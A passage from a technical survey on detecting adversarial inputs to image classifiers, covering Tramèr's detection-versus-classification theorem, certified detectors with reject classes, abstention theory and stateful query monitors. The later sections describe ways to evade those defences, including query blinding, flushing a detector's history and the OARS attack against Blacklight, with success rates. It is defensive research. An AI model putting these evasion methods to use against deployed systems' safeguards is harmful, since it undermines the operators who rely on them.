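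Lee's claim implies a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255. A model's robust accuracy can't rise as the perturbation budget grows, so none of the CIFAR-10 models in the L∞ comparison can exceed 75.28% at 10/255. Hendrycks and Gimpel's claim implies 76% on ImageNet at 5/255, where no model in the comparison can exceed 62.12%. Both implied accuracies are therefore still higher than these classifiers can reach, though the gap for Lee's claim may now be as small as six percentage points.

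Newer results also need converting before anyone can check them. *A Few Large Shifts* reports that a detector raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained classifier from 55.88% to 83.08% under an adaptive attack. The 83.08% figure again leaves out errors on clean images, so it isn't a robust accuracy with detection.

### The certified comparison

Weak attacks can't inflate certified accuracy. Tramèr compared a certified classifier from 2020 with a certified detector that Sheikholeslami and colleagues published in 2021, both for CIFAR-10 with L∞ budgets:

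| Certified classifier | Certified detector at twice the distance |
|---|---|
| 39% at 4/255 | 37% at 8/255 |
| 33% at 8/255 | 32% at 16/255 |

The detector was almost exactly as accurate as the classifier was at half the distance. When both faced the same perturbation budget of 8/255, rejection raised certified accuracy only from 33% to 37%.

The theorem didn't require such a close match. Tramèr notes that slow computation could plausibly produce much better certified classifiers, since checking every input within the budget could in principle certify any robust classifier. The agreement between two pairs of numbers is still encouraging, because both systems run efficiently and neither came from Tramèr's constructions.

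### Whether the slow classifier matters

For a CIFAR-10 image and a radius of 4/255, the first construction has to search a space of about $10^{2931}$ images, because each of the 3,072 pixel values can take up to nine 8-bit values. Gradient descent would be faster, but it can miss the accepted inputs. A sceptic could therefore accept that a detector implies a very robust but unusable classifier and still see no reason to doubt the detector.

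Tramèr answers that nobody knows how to turn extra computation into much better robustness. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the difficulty is generalising to new ones. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for a synthetic task, robust classification needs more data than standard classification, however much computation is available. The derived classifier uses no more data than the detector, and uses its extra computation only after training. A sudden jump in robustness would therefore be surprising, but Tramèr acknowledges that the question is open.

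Later evidence on image classifiers mostly supports the view that detecting adversarial inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss report in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) that Croce and colleagues tested several defences that do extra computation on each input, and that none improved on ordinary robust classifiers under adaptive attacks.

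The evidence from language models is more favourable to extra computation. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer before answering. The success rates of various attacks fell, in many cases to near zero, even though the researchers had done no adversarial training for these tasks.

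*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found similar gains in smaller open models, but longer reasoning made the models less robust when the reasoning steps were exposed. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation helps most when a model is already robust. These results weaken the general premise that more computation can't improve robustness. They are only indirect evidence about Tramèr's check, because reasoning about a prompt is very different from searching for an accepted image within a small distance.

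Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, studied attackers and defenders with limited computation. They compared detecting adversarial inputs with "mitigation", which means answering them correctly. They proved that the two are equivalent for classification but not for generative tasks, in which an input can have many valid answers. Under cryptographic assumptions, they constructed a generative task on which a defender can mitigate attacks but can't detect them.

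In the 2025 paper with Struss, Gluch and colleagues also proved that a defence that computes further after seeing the input can be stronger than any fixed model of limited size, again for a specially constructed generative task. They point out that Tramèr's theorem doesn't apply to their setting, where attackers can submit any input, not just a slightly altered one. Their argument for classification relies on each input having only one correct label, so that two conflicting labels reveal an error, whereas two different answers to a generative task may both be right.

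### What the doubled distance is worth

A factor of two in the perturbation budget can change robust accuracy considerably. In 2022, the best CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 79% robust accuracy at 4/255. The converse construction would turn it into a detector with 79% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255, where the best classifiers of the time reached only about 67%, but the detector's clean accuracy would also be only 79%.

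This gain depends on Tramèr's lenient treatment of rejection. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* generalises the converse theorem, for two classes, to its stricter measure, in which rejections within αε count as errors. The detector rejects inputs within δε of the classifier's boundary. Its robust error at ε is then no higher than the classifier's robust error at

$$\epsilon' = \max(\alpha + \delta,\; 1 - \delta)\,\epsilon$$

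The smallest value of ε′ comes from setting δ to (1 − α)/2, which gives

$$\epsilon' = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,\epsilon$$

At α = 0, the general bound reduces to Tramèr's ε/2. At α = 0.5, the classifier has to be robust at 0.75ε, so the detector's advantage shrinks from a factor of 2 to about 1.33, and at α = 1 it disappears. The paper also proves that the bound is tight in the worst case.

The same paper turns the converse construction into a practical method called consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR). CPR runs PGD from an input, instead of checking every neighbour, and rejects the input if the label changes. On CIFAR-10, the researchers used a radius of about 1.4/255 so that CPR would reject only about 5% of correctly labelled clean images. This is well below the 4/255 that the theorem would require for a budget of 8/255. Under their adaptive attacks at 8/255, CPR's robust accuracy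 with detection was 57.1%, compared with 50.0% for the same kind of adversarially trained classifier when it rejected low-confidence inputs instead.

In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also looked for a faster alternative to Tramèr's constructions. Their detectors estimate how quickly a classifier's output can change near an input, and reject the input if a small perturbation could have moved it across the decision boundary. On a standard CIFAR-10 network with an L2 budget of 0.5, one of these detectors rejected 93.6% of clean images. On an adversarially trained network, it rejected 32.2% of clean images and still caught at least 99% of attacks.

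Even the improved detector accepts only 67.8% of clean images, so its robust accuracy with detection can't exceed 67.8%. The best classifier in Bunzel's comparison labels 87.28% of images correctly at the same budget without rejecting any. That classifier is probably a much stronger network than the one Zhang and colleagues used, but the comparison shows how much accuracy a detector can lose through false alarms.

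Rejection may be more valuable when the defender can adapt to the inputs. In *transductive* learning, the defender receives the unlabelled test inputs, including any the attacker has altered, before choosing a classifier. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) combines this with Tramèr's converse construction, rejecting inputs within ε/3 of the boundary. In theory, if some classifier is perfectly robust at a given distance, transduction alone can handle attacks of half that distance, and transduction with rejection can handle one and a half times that distance. However, the theoretical algorithm is slow and may fail to find a suitable classifier even when one exists.

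A practical version reached 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier cited for comparison. The best classifier in Bunzel's comparison has since reached 75.28% without transduction or rejection.

### Attacks without a true distance

Both proofs rely on properties of the distance measure. The proof of the converse also requires a point halfway between any two inputs. Such a point always exists under L2 and L∞ distance, but may not when distance is the number of altered pixels. For example, if two images differ in three pixels, any third image differs from at least one of them in two or more pixels, so it can't be halfway between them.

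Relying on the triangle inequality is a more serious problem for adversarial patches, where the attacker can change the pixels inside one small area arbitrarily. Suppose the attacker can overwrite one 5-by-5 square of a 32-by-32 image. If the detector rejects the result, Tramèr's classifier searches the images reachable by overwriting another 5-by-5 square. It might find an accepted image that differs from the original in two opposite corners. No single patch could have produced that image, so the detector may label it wrongly and still be robust to every single-patch attack.

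The argument does work if one counts patches instead of measuring the size of a single patch. The number of 5-by-5 squares needed to cover the differences between two images obeys the triangle inequality, so a detector that is robust to any two patches yields a classifier that is robust to any one patch.

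## Rejection trained or certified against the worst case

Tramèr's constructions are too slow to run, so a practical detector has to learn which inputs to reject. Several research groups have tried to achieve this by training against an adaptive attacker. At each step they search for an altered input that would get past the system with a wrong label, then train the system to label that input correctly or reject it. Yin and colleagues' per-class detectors were an early example, but a better attack showed that they were much less robust than they had seemed.

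### Confidence that fades with distance

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to be confident everywhere within the perturbation budget. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training and Detection* (2019), Stutz, Hein and Schiele point out that this lowers accuracy, especially on complex datasets, and generalises poorly to larger perturbations and other kinds of attack. Their alternative, CCAT, trains the network to become less confident as the perturbation grows. The system then rejects any input whose highest class probability is below a threshold.

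For a perturbation δ of an image with label $y$, the target probabilities are

$$t_y = \lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{C}, \qquad t_i = \frac{1-\lambda}{C} \ \text{ for } i \neq y, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

where ρ controls how quickly the confidence fades. Suppose there are ten classes and ρ is 10. For a clean image, the correct class has a target of 1. At a tenth of the budget its target is already down to 0.41, and at half the budget it is 0.101, barely above the 0.1 that every class gets at the edge.

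The training loss adds the usual loss on clean images to the loss on attacked images with these faded targets:

$$L(x, y) + L(x+\delta^*, t), \qquad \delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon}\; \max_{k \neq y}\, p_k(x+\delta)$$

The attack maximizes confidence in a wrong label, since a high-confidence error would pass the threshold. Hosseini and colleagues' NULL labelling also used graded targets, but CCAT needs no extra class because it spreads the probability over the real ones. Stutz and colleagues hoped that a network trained to be uncertain at the edge of the budget would stay uncertain beyond it, but the loss does not enforce this.

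### Learning when to abstain

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, used an extra class instead. Their method, CARL, lets the network choose how to handle each attacked image. With $p_\bot$ for the probability of the extra class, it minimises

$$-\log p_y(x) \;-\; \lambda \log\big(p_y(x') + p_\bot(x')\big)$$

plus a term that discourages the output from changing steeply with the pixels. If an attacked image has a probability of 0.1 for the correct class and 0.8 for the extra class, its loss is only 0.11. Ordinary adversarial training would give it a loss of 2.3 and push it towards the correct class. Laidlaw and Feizi also tried multiplying the two classes' separate losses, which worked about equally well.

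To find $x'$, the attack has to beat both acceptable answers at once, so it maximises

$$\max_{i \neq y, \bot} Z(x')_i - \max\big(Z(x')_y,\, Z(x')_\bot\big)$$

which is positive exactly when a wrong class wins. This was harder to optimise than it looks. Networks trained against one version of the attack tended to be weak against another, so the researchers switched between versions at random. The attack also sometimes stepped right over a narrow gap between the region of the correct class and the region of the extra class. They shrank the step size during each attack to find such gaps.

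For comparison, they applied the rule later used in CPR to an adversarially trained classifier, rejecting any input whose label PGD could change within a distance γ. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The CARL networks use the multiplied loss, and in their last column an image counts if any of six attacks succeeded on it.

| System | Clean images labelled correctly | Clean images rejected | Clean images mislabelled | Images open to attack |
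|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| Same, γ = 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| Same, γ = 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| CARL, λ = 1/2 | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% |
| CARL, λ = 1 | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% |

CARL did slightly better than the simple rule at similar settings, and it is much faster because it doesn't have to attack every input. But both systems achieve their safety by rejecting a third to a half of clean images. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved for two classes that a trade-off of this kind exists no matter which region is chosen for rejection.

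Before Tramèr showed the factor of two, Laidlaw and Feizi also proved a related result about the simple rule. If $F(r)$ is the base classifier's robust error at distance $r$, the rule fails on a share $F(\gamma)$ of clean images, and an attacker with budget ε can succeed on at most a share $F(\epsilon - \gamma)$. With γ = ε/2, both are $F(\epsilon/2)$. If PGD finds every label change within 4/255, the 62.9% in the table would therefore be the rule's robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. CARL with λ = 1/2 can't exceed 64.4% on that measure, so its advantage over the simple rule would be at most 1.5 percentage points.

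### Rectified confidence

A network's confidence is the probability it assigns to the label it picks. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) considered what a detector could do if it knew the probability assigned to the correct label instead, which they call the true confidence. On PGD images made against an adversarially trained network, rejecting by ordinary confidence raised accuracy among the accepted images from 53.58% to 57.23%, while rejecting by true confidence raised it to 88.75%.

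True confidence works so well because probabilities add up to 1. If the network gives its chosen label more than half of the probability, a correct label has a true confidence above 0.5 and a wrong one leaves less than 0.5 for the correct class. No real detector knows the correct label, so Pang and colleagues trained a small additional network $A(x)$, with outputs between 0 and 1, to estimate how much to reduce the confidence:

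$$\text{rectified confidence} = p_{\max}(x) \cdot A(x), \qquad \text{ideally } A(x) = \frac{p_y(x)}{p_{\max}(x)}$$

If $A$ is within ξ/2 of its ideal value and the ordinary confidence exceeds $1/(2-\xi)$, then the rectified confidence is provably above 0.5 for every correct label and below 0.5 for every wrong one.

Suppose ξ is 0.2, so the confidence has to exceed 0.56. The network labels an image of a 3 as an 8 with a probability of 0.7 and gives 3 a probability of 0.2. The ideal $A$ is then 0.29. Even if the estimate is 0.1 too high, the rectified confidence is only 0.27, and the system rejects the image. For a real 8 with the same confidence, the ideal $A$ is 1, so the rectified confidence is at least 0.63 even if the estimate is 0.1 too low.

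The theorem moves the difficulty from the classifier to $A$, which is also a neural network that an attacker can try to fool. The defender also can't check whether $A$ is accurate enough on a given input, because that requires knowing the correct label. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that only about half of the adversarial images in their test met the theorem's conditions. They also estimate that learning $A$ with ξ = 0.1 is about as hard as a classification task with 20 classes, and that learning it robustly is comparable to training a certified classifier.

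### How the three methods compare

Pang and colleagues tested all three methods on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of network. They set each threshold to reject at most 5% of correctly labelled inputs and measured accuracy on the inputs the system accepted. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

| Training and rejection rule | Clean | PGD, L∞ 8/255 | PGD, L∞ 16/255 | PGD, L2 0.5 | Multi-target, L∞ 8/255 |
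|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, confidence | 86.52% | 57.30% | 34.77% | 69.10% | – |
| TRADES, confidence | 86.07% | 57.62% | 37.55% | 67.88% | 53.69% |
| CCAT, confidence | 92.44% | 51.68% | 45.12% | 67.07% | 34.21% |
| CARL | 85.54% | 51.67% | 30.41% | 65.98% | 46.17% |
| Adversarial training, rectified confidence | 86.91% | 58.21% | 35.32% | 70.24% | 56.18% |

CCAT kept the best clean accuracy and performed best when the L∞ budget doubled to 16/255, which supports the claim that it generalises to larger perturbations. But it had no advantage under the L2 attack. It also did far worse under the multi-target attack, which targets each wrong class in turn, even at the normal budget of 8/255, so the PGD results had overstated its robustness.

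These figures leave out rejected images. If a system rejected 90 of 100 attacked images, labelled five correctly and mislabelled five, it would score 50%, even though it mislabelled only 5% of the images. CCAT's 34.21% therefore doesn't measure how often an attack succeeds. Pang and colleagues were also testing competitors of their own method, and all the attacks in the table were designed only to fool the classifier.

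Rectified confidence improved on plain confidence by only about one percentage point under PGD. Under AutoAttack, it appeared to raise accuracy from 48.62% to 84.32%, but AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails, so the rejector mostly had to distinguish clean images from images altered by attacks that didn't try to evade it.

In a more demanding test, Pang and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner attack to both fool the classifier and obtain a high rectified confidence. The L2 distance needed rose from 0.87 to 3.28, compared with a rise from 0.85 to 2.42 for a rival rejector. However, they counted an attack as successful only if the image's score was above the median for the training images. A threshold that high would reject about half of the training images, so evading a usable threshold should take less distortion.

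### Interval bounds

All of these results depend on the attacks tried, whereas certified results do not. Certification usually starts with interval bound propagation, which Gowal and colleagues and Mirman and colleagues introduced in 2018. It replaces each pixel value with the range of values the attacker could give it, then works out the range of every unit in the network, layer by layer.

If a layer's inputs have midpoints $m$ and half-widths $r$, and the layer has weights $W$ and biases $b$, then its outputs before the activation function have

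$$\text{midpoints } Wm + b, \qquad \text{half-widths } |W|\, r$$

Suppose one pixel value can range from 0.4 to 0.6 and another from 0.1 to 0.3, and a unit computes twice the first minus three times the second. The result's range has a midpoint of 0.4 and a half-width of 0.5, so it runs from −0.1 to 0.9. If the unit then replaces negative values with 0, the next layer receives a range of 0 to 0.9.

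This takes only about as much computation as running the network twice, but the ranges become too wide because the method treats every unit as independent. Suppose two units both copy the first pixel, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the method gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) describes how these errors accumulate across layers. Developers therefore also use the bounds during training, minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the loss on the attacks they have found.

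### Certifying an extra class

Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, extended interval bounds to a network with an extra class. For every input within the budget, the correct class or the extra class has to beat each wrong class $k$:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \leq \epsilon}\; \max\big(Z(x')_y - Z(x')_k,\; Z(x')_\bot - Z(x')_k\big) \geq 0$$

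Suppose that interval bounds give these logits for a picture of a cat:

| Class | Lowest logit | Highest logit |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Dog | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Truck | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Extra class | 4.5 | 6.0 |

The cat's lowest logit is above the truck's highest, so no attack can produce the label "truck". The cat's lowest logit isn't above the dog's highest, so an ordinary certificate would fail. But the extra class's logit never falls below 4.5 and the dog's never rises above 4.0, so no attack can produce the label "dog", and the system will either label the picture "cat" or reject it. If the unaltered picture has logits of 4.9 for the cat and 4.6 for the extra class, the system accepts it and labels it correctly.

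Sometimes neither acceptable class beats a rival over the whole range, but at every point at least one of them does. Suppose a hidden unit $h$ ranges from 0 to 1, the cat leads the dog by $1 - 2h$, and the extra class leads the dog by $2h - 0.5$. Each lead is negative for some $h$, so checking them separately can't rule out the dog. But their average is always 0.25, and the larger lead is at least the average, so the dog never wins. In general, the verifier looks for a weighted average of the two leads that stays above 0 for all values within the bounds.

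In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) describe the training loss as a weighted sum of three parts: the loss on clean images, the worst-case loss for the correct class, and the worst-case value of the smaller of two losses, one for the correct class and one for the extra class. Training uses computable upper bounds on the two worst-case parts.

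The guarantee reduces accuracy on clean images. The detector that Sheikholeslami and colleagues trained, which appears in Tramèr's certified comparison, had an error of 55.6% on clean CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 66.37% at 16/255. At the larger budget, its certified error was only slightly higher than its clean error.

### Several extra classes

One extra class may be too simple to cover all the attacks on a dataset. Baharlouei and colleagues therefore used several, and rejected an input if any of them scored highest. In principle, one more layer could merge them into a single class, but interval bounds get looser with each layer. In a demonstration with 400 points, the bounds failed for 13 points in a two-layer network with two extra classes, and for 21 points in a three-layer network with one.

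Adding more classes helped only up to a limit. On CIFAR-10, four extra classes worked best, and the network did worse with ten than with one because several of the classes caught the same attacks. Baharlouei and colleagues call this "model degeneracy". The verifier proves its condition with a weighted average, so the researchers added a penalty for any extra class whose mean weight over a batch of images was too small. With this penalty, performance hardly varied between four and twenty extra classes, so developers no longer had to search for the right number.

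They report that using several extra classes instead of one raised certified accuracy by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on MNIST, for various budgets. Checking the shallow CIFAR-10 networks with β-CROWN, a slower but more precise verifier, added another one to two percentage points.

For deeper networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they list a robust error of 60.29%, compared with 63.63% for one extra class and 65.23% for interval bounds alone. The respective clean errors were 56.44%, 55.60% and 50.51%, so adding a reject option lowered robust error but raised clean error. They label these robust errors as success rates of PGD, although 63.63% is the bound that Sheikholeslami and colleagues proved. The comparison may therefore mix measured and certified errors.

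### The price of rejection

A certificate of this kind still lets an attacker cause rejections. In the cat example, the extra class can reach 6.0 and the cat at most 5.0, so a slight change may make the system reject the picture. Tramèr's measure counts this as a success for the defense. But an attacker who can alter every image sent to the system could stop it from answering at all, which is a denial-of-service attack.

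How much this matters depends on the application. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that an uncertain self-driving car could come to a controlled stop, and that a medical system could ask for further tests. Both are better than a wrong answer. But an attacker who can trigger these responses with a sticker or a few altered pixels can block a road or overload a clinic without causing a misclassification.

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* therefore penalizes rejections less as the perturbation grows, while a wrong label has a penalty of 1. For example, the rejection penalty could fall linearly from 1 for a clean image to 0 for a perturbation of 8/255. A system that an attacker can force to reject at 1/255 would then have a loss of 0.875, while one that answers correctly up to 6/255 and rejects beyond it would have a loss of at most 0.25. The cut-off at αε is another such penalty, which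 drops from 1 to 0 in a single step. On CIFAR-10, consistent prediction-based rejection lowered the total loss by at least 7.3% for the rejection penalties tested, under attacks both seen and unseen in training.

A simpler option is a fixed penalty $d$ for every rejection. Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani (2024), in *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification*, studied this for linear classifiers with two classes and $d$ below 0.5. They found that training with a convex loss, the easiest kind to minimise, doesn't generally produce the classifier with the lowest worst-case penalty. They proposed two non-convex losses instead, but tested them only on synthetic data. A fixed penalty also ignores the size of the change, so it is the same for rejecting an invisibly altered image as for rejecting a heavily altered one.

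### Abstaining on arbitrary inputs

In 2020, Goldwasser and colleagues introduced PQ learning, a learning theory setting that allows abstention and assumes no perturbation budget. The learner gets labelled examples from one distribution, P, and unlabelled test inputs from another, Q, which an attacker may choose. It must make few errors on the test inputs it labels and rarely reject inputs from P.

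This is possible if the correct labels follow a rule from a known, sufficiently simple family. Suppose the rule is that numbers above an unknown cut-off are positive, and that the largest negative training example is 4.9 and the smallest positive one is 5.1. Every cut-off that fits the examples makes 3 negative and 1,000 positive, so the learner can label both safely, however far 1,000 is from the training data. It rejects only inputs between 4.9 and 5.1. Ordinary inputs seldom fall in that gap if there are enough training examples.

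Goel and colleagues extended this to a stream of inputs in 2024. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner sees either an ordinary input from a fixed distribution or one that an attacker has chosen, without knowing which. It predicts one of two labels or abstains, then learns the correct label. Its combined error is

$$\#\{\text{wrong predictions}\} + \#\{\text{abstentions on ordinary inputs}\}$$

The learner incurs no penalty for abstaining on the attacker's inputs. The guarantees depend on the family's VC dimension, $d$, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, it can keep the expected combined error to the order of $d^2 \log T$. For a learner without that knowledge, Goel and colleagues achieved an error of about $\sqrt{T}$ for families with $d = 1$, and about $\sqrt{dT}$ for rectangles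 aligned with the axes.

Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that the gap exists even for some families with $d = 1$, where a learner that doesn't know the distribution can't do better than the order of $\sqrt{T}$. Their proof splits the stream into blocks that look alike, only one of which contains ordinary inputs. With a million rounds, there are about 1,000 blocks of 1,000 inputs each. In each block, about one input in 1,000 is positive until the learner has found the positive value, and finding it doesn't help with later blocks.

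A learner that always abstains is penalized on all 1,000 ordinary inputs. One that predicts "negative" until it finds the positive value makes up to one mistake per block, which also adds up to hundreds of errors. The learner can't avoid both penalties because it doesn't know which block is the ordinary one.

Edelman and Goel also gave an algorithm for unknown distributions. It predicts only when a few past examples support a label so strongly that a mistake would rule out many of the remaining possibilities. This limits the number of mistakes, and the attacker can't make the algorithm abstain on many ordinary inputs. For straight-line boundaries in a plane, the combined error over $T$ rounds is at most about $T^{2/3}$, or 10,000 in a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. Blum and colleagues had shown in 2021 that an attacker who adds correctly labelled training examples can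 prevent robust learning of such boundaries when the learner can't abstain. In 2025, Heinzler studied the harder case in which no rule in the family has to fit all the labels.

These guarantees cover inputs of any kind, including ones that look nothing like the training data, whereas a certified extra class covers only small changes to an image. But they rely on Edelman and Goel's assumptions that the labels follow a rule from a simple family and that the learner sees the correct label after every round. Nobody knows such a family for photographs, and a deployed classifier seldom receives the correct labels. The theory also treats a slightly altered picture of a cat as the attacker's input, so a learner can reject every such picture without penalty.

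## Detectors facing attackers who can only send queries

Most of the detectors described so far failed in the white-box setting. They might still be useful when a company offers a classifier over the internet but keeps its parameters secret, because the attacker can't compute gradients directly.

One way around this is a transfer attack from a substitute model. Alternatively, the attacker can send many slightly different versions of one image and watch how the answers change. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can compute its loss $L$ on $n$ noisy copies of the image and estimate the gradient:

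$$\nabla L(x) \approx \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x+\sigma u_i)\, u_i$$

where each $u_i$ is a random direction and σ sets the size of the noise. This is the core of the NES attack. If the service returns only labels, the Boundary attack and HopSkipJump (HSJA) start from an image that already has the wrong label and gradually move it towards the original.

### Reject labels and substitute models

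In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) attacked nine defences with substitute models. Two of these defences, Roth's noise test from *The Odds are Odd* and Buffer Zones, can reject an input by giving it a null label. Buffer Zones, which some of the *Beware the Black-Box* researchers had developed, uses several classifiers that each apply their own secret transformation to the image, and it rejects the image unless they all agree.

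The adaptive attacker has some of the defender's training images, from 1% to 100% of them, and proceeds as follows:

1. Send the images to the defended system and record its labels.
2. Train a substitute on those labels.
3. Make a new version of each image by moving it a step along the sign of the substitute's gradient, and add the new versions to the set.
4. Repeat until the substitute has been through four rounds of training, then attack it with standard white-box methods.

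The attacker's image set doubles between rounds, so an attacker who starts with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images needs labels for 400,000 images by the last round, while one who starts with 1% of them needs labels for 4,000.

When the system has a null label, this attack succeeds only if an adversarial image gets a wrong label other than null. The attacker also discards every training image that the system labels null, so the substitute never learns a null class. Mahmood and colleagues made this choice because an untargeted attack on the substitute might otherwise push images into that class.

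The table shows how often an untargeted attack on CIFAR-10 failed because the system either labelled the image correctly or rejected it. The attack is the momentum iterative method, which is related to PGD.

| Attacker's share of the training data | No defence | Odds are Odd | Buffer Zones, eight classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 89.7% | 99.3% |
| 25% | 59.7% | 75.8% | 97.1% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 61.1% | 94.7% |
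| 75% | 39.2% | 58.8% | 94.2% |
| 100% | 25.9% | 57.8% | 92.6% |
| 100%, original labels and no queries | 38.4% | 61.7% | 89.2% |

Both defences helped but also rejected many ordinary images. Clean accuracy fell from 92.8% to 71.4% with the noise test and to 75.7% with Buffer Zones. Their robust accuracy with detection can't exceed these reduced figures. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, the noise test was almost useless. The attack using all the training data failed 13.5% of the time against the noise test and 11.1% with no defence. Buffer Zones stopped 92.0% of the attacks on this dataset.

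The last row of the table suggests that the attack on Buffer Zones was weaker than it could have been. As expected, querying the undefended network made the attack more effective, but querying Buffer Zones made it less effective. This may be because the attack discarded the rejected images, which carry information about where the detector rejects. Mahmood and colleagues left open whether a substitute with a null class would do better, but Carlini and Wagner's successful transfer attacks in 2017 used a substitute with an extra class.

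### Watching the sequence of queries

A search with many queries leaves a trace that a single adversarial image does not, because the attacker has to send many near-copies of the same picture. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed looking for this pattern. Their detector stores each account's recent queries and compares every new query with them. An encoder network $E$ turns each image into 256 numbers, and the detector averages the distances from the new query to its 50 nearest stored neighbours $x_{(i)}$:

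$$d(x) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} \|E(x) - E(x_{(i)})\|_2$$

If $d(x)$ is below a threshold, the service cancels the account and clears its history. The researchers trained the encoder to give similar codes to an image and to its rotated, shifted or brightened copies, so that such changes would not hide an attack. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of the training images when those images are sent in random order. An honest customer who sends thousands of images could therefore lose their account.

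This scheme makes the attacker open a new account after each detection, so the number of detections measures how much it hinders an attack. It does not make attacks fail: on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), the Boundary attack always succeeded, after an average of 14,720 queries and 288 detections. NES also always succeeded, after 325,200 queries and 6,377 detections. The scheme detected NES about once every 51 queries, the highest rate possible, because it needs 50 stored queries before it can flag another.

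Chen and colleagues then tried to evade their own detector with "query blinding", which disguises each query while trying to keep its label the same. The best version used an autoencoder trained to produce varied images that a classifier gives the same label. Combined with NES, it succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections. An attacker limited to one account could instead send enough unrelated images before each detection to push earlier queries out of the detector's history. Chen and colleagues estimated that, with a history of 10,000 queries, this would cost about $1,500 per adversarial image at Google's prices, compared with $20 without the defence.

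### Blacklight

Attackers can often get accounts cheaply and share their progress between them. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020; final version 2022) therefore compared each query with those from all accounts, and rejected suspicious queries instead of banning users.

Comparing every pair of images would take too long, so Blacklight reduces each image to a short fingerprint. It first rounds the pixel values to steps of 50 on the 0-to-255 scale, which removes small changes. It then hashes every run of 20 consecutive values with a secret random value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 such runs, and the 50 highest hashes form the fingerprint. If more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of any earlier query, Blacklight rejects the new query.

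Blacklight detected all five attacks on four image datasets, usually within seven queries, though the Boundary attack took 19 to 48. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries, even when the attacker kept querying after rejections. Attackers who kept opening accounts succeeded against Chen's scheme 78% to 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. That scheme flagged fewer than 2% of their queries because it cleared its history after every detection.

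Blacklight has to clear its records occasionally, so an attacker could stop after each rejection and resume after the next reset. With daily resets, the fastest such attack would take about three years.

Li and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows every setting except the secret value and changes each query just enough to alter its fingerprint. They found that the accumulated changes exceeded the perturbation budget after 23 queries if no hashes could match, or after 533 if the attacker stayed just below the threshold. But the budget limits only the final adversarial image, so the queries used to find it can be much noisier.

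### Using rejections as information

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, modified existing query attacks to use rejections to learn something about which queries the detector treats as similar. They called their method Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS). To estimate a gradient, the attacker sends noisy copies of the image at a medium noise level. If the service rejects too many, the attacker increases the noise, and otherwise reduces it. This binary search soon finds the smallest noise level at which copies usually get through. The attacker then estimates the gradient at that level and replaces any query that the service still rejects. OARS tunes the length of each step and the search for the decision boundary in the same way.

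The table shows the results against Blacklight with a budget of 0.05. The ordinary versions of all six attacks had a success rate of 0%. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Attack with OARS | Success, CIFAR-10 | Queries | Success, ImageNet | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% | 1,540 | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square | 93% | 218 | 84% | 173 |
| HSJA | 82% | 1,615 | 50% | 27,620 |
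| QEBA | 98% | 1,294 | 50% | 37,924 |
| SurFree | 81% | 145 | 93% | 1,006 |
| Boundary | 98% | 3,302 | 38% | 4,262 |

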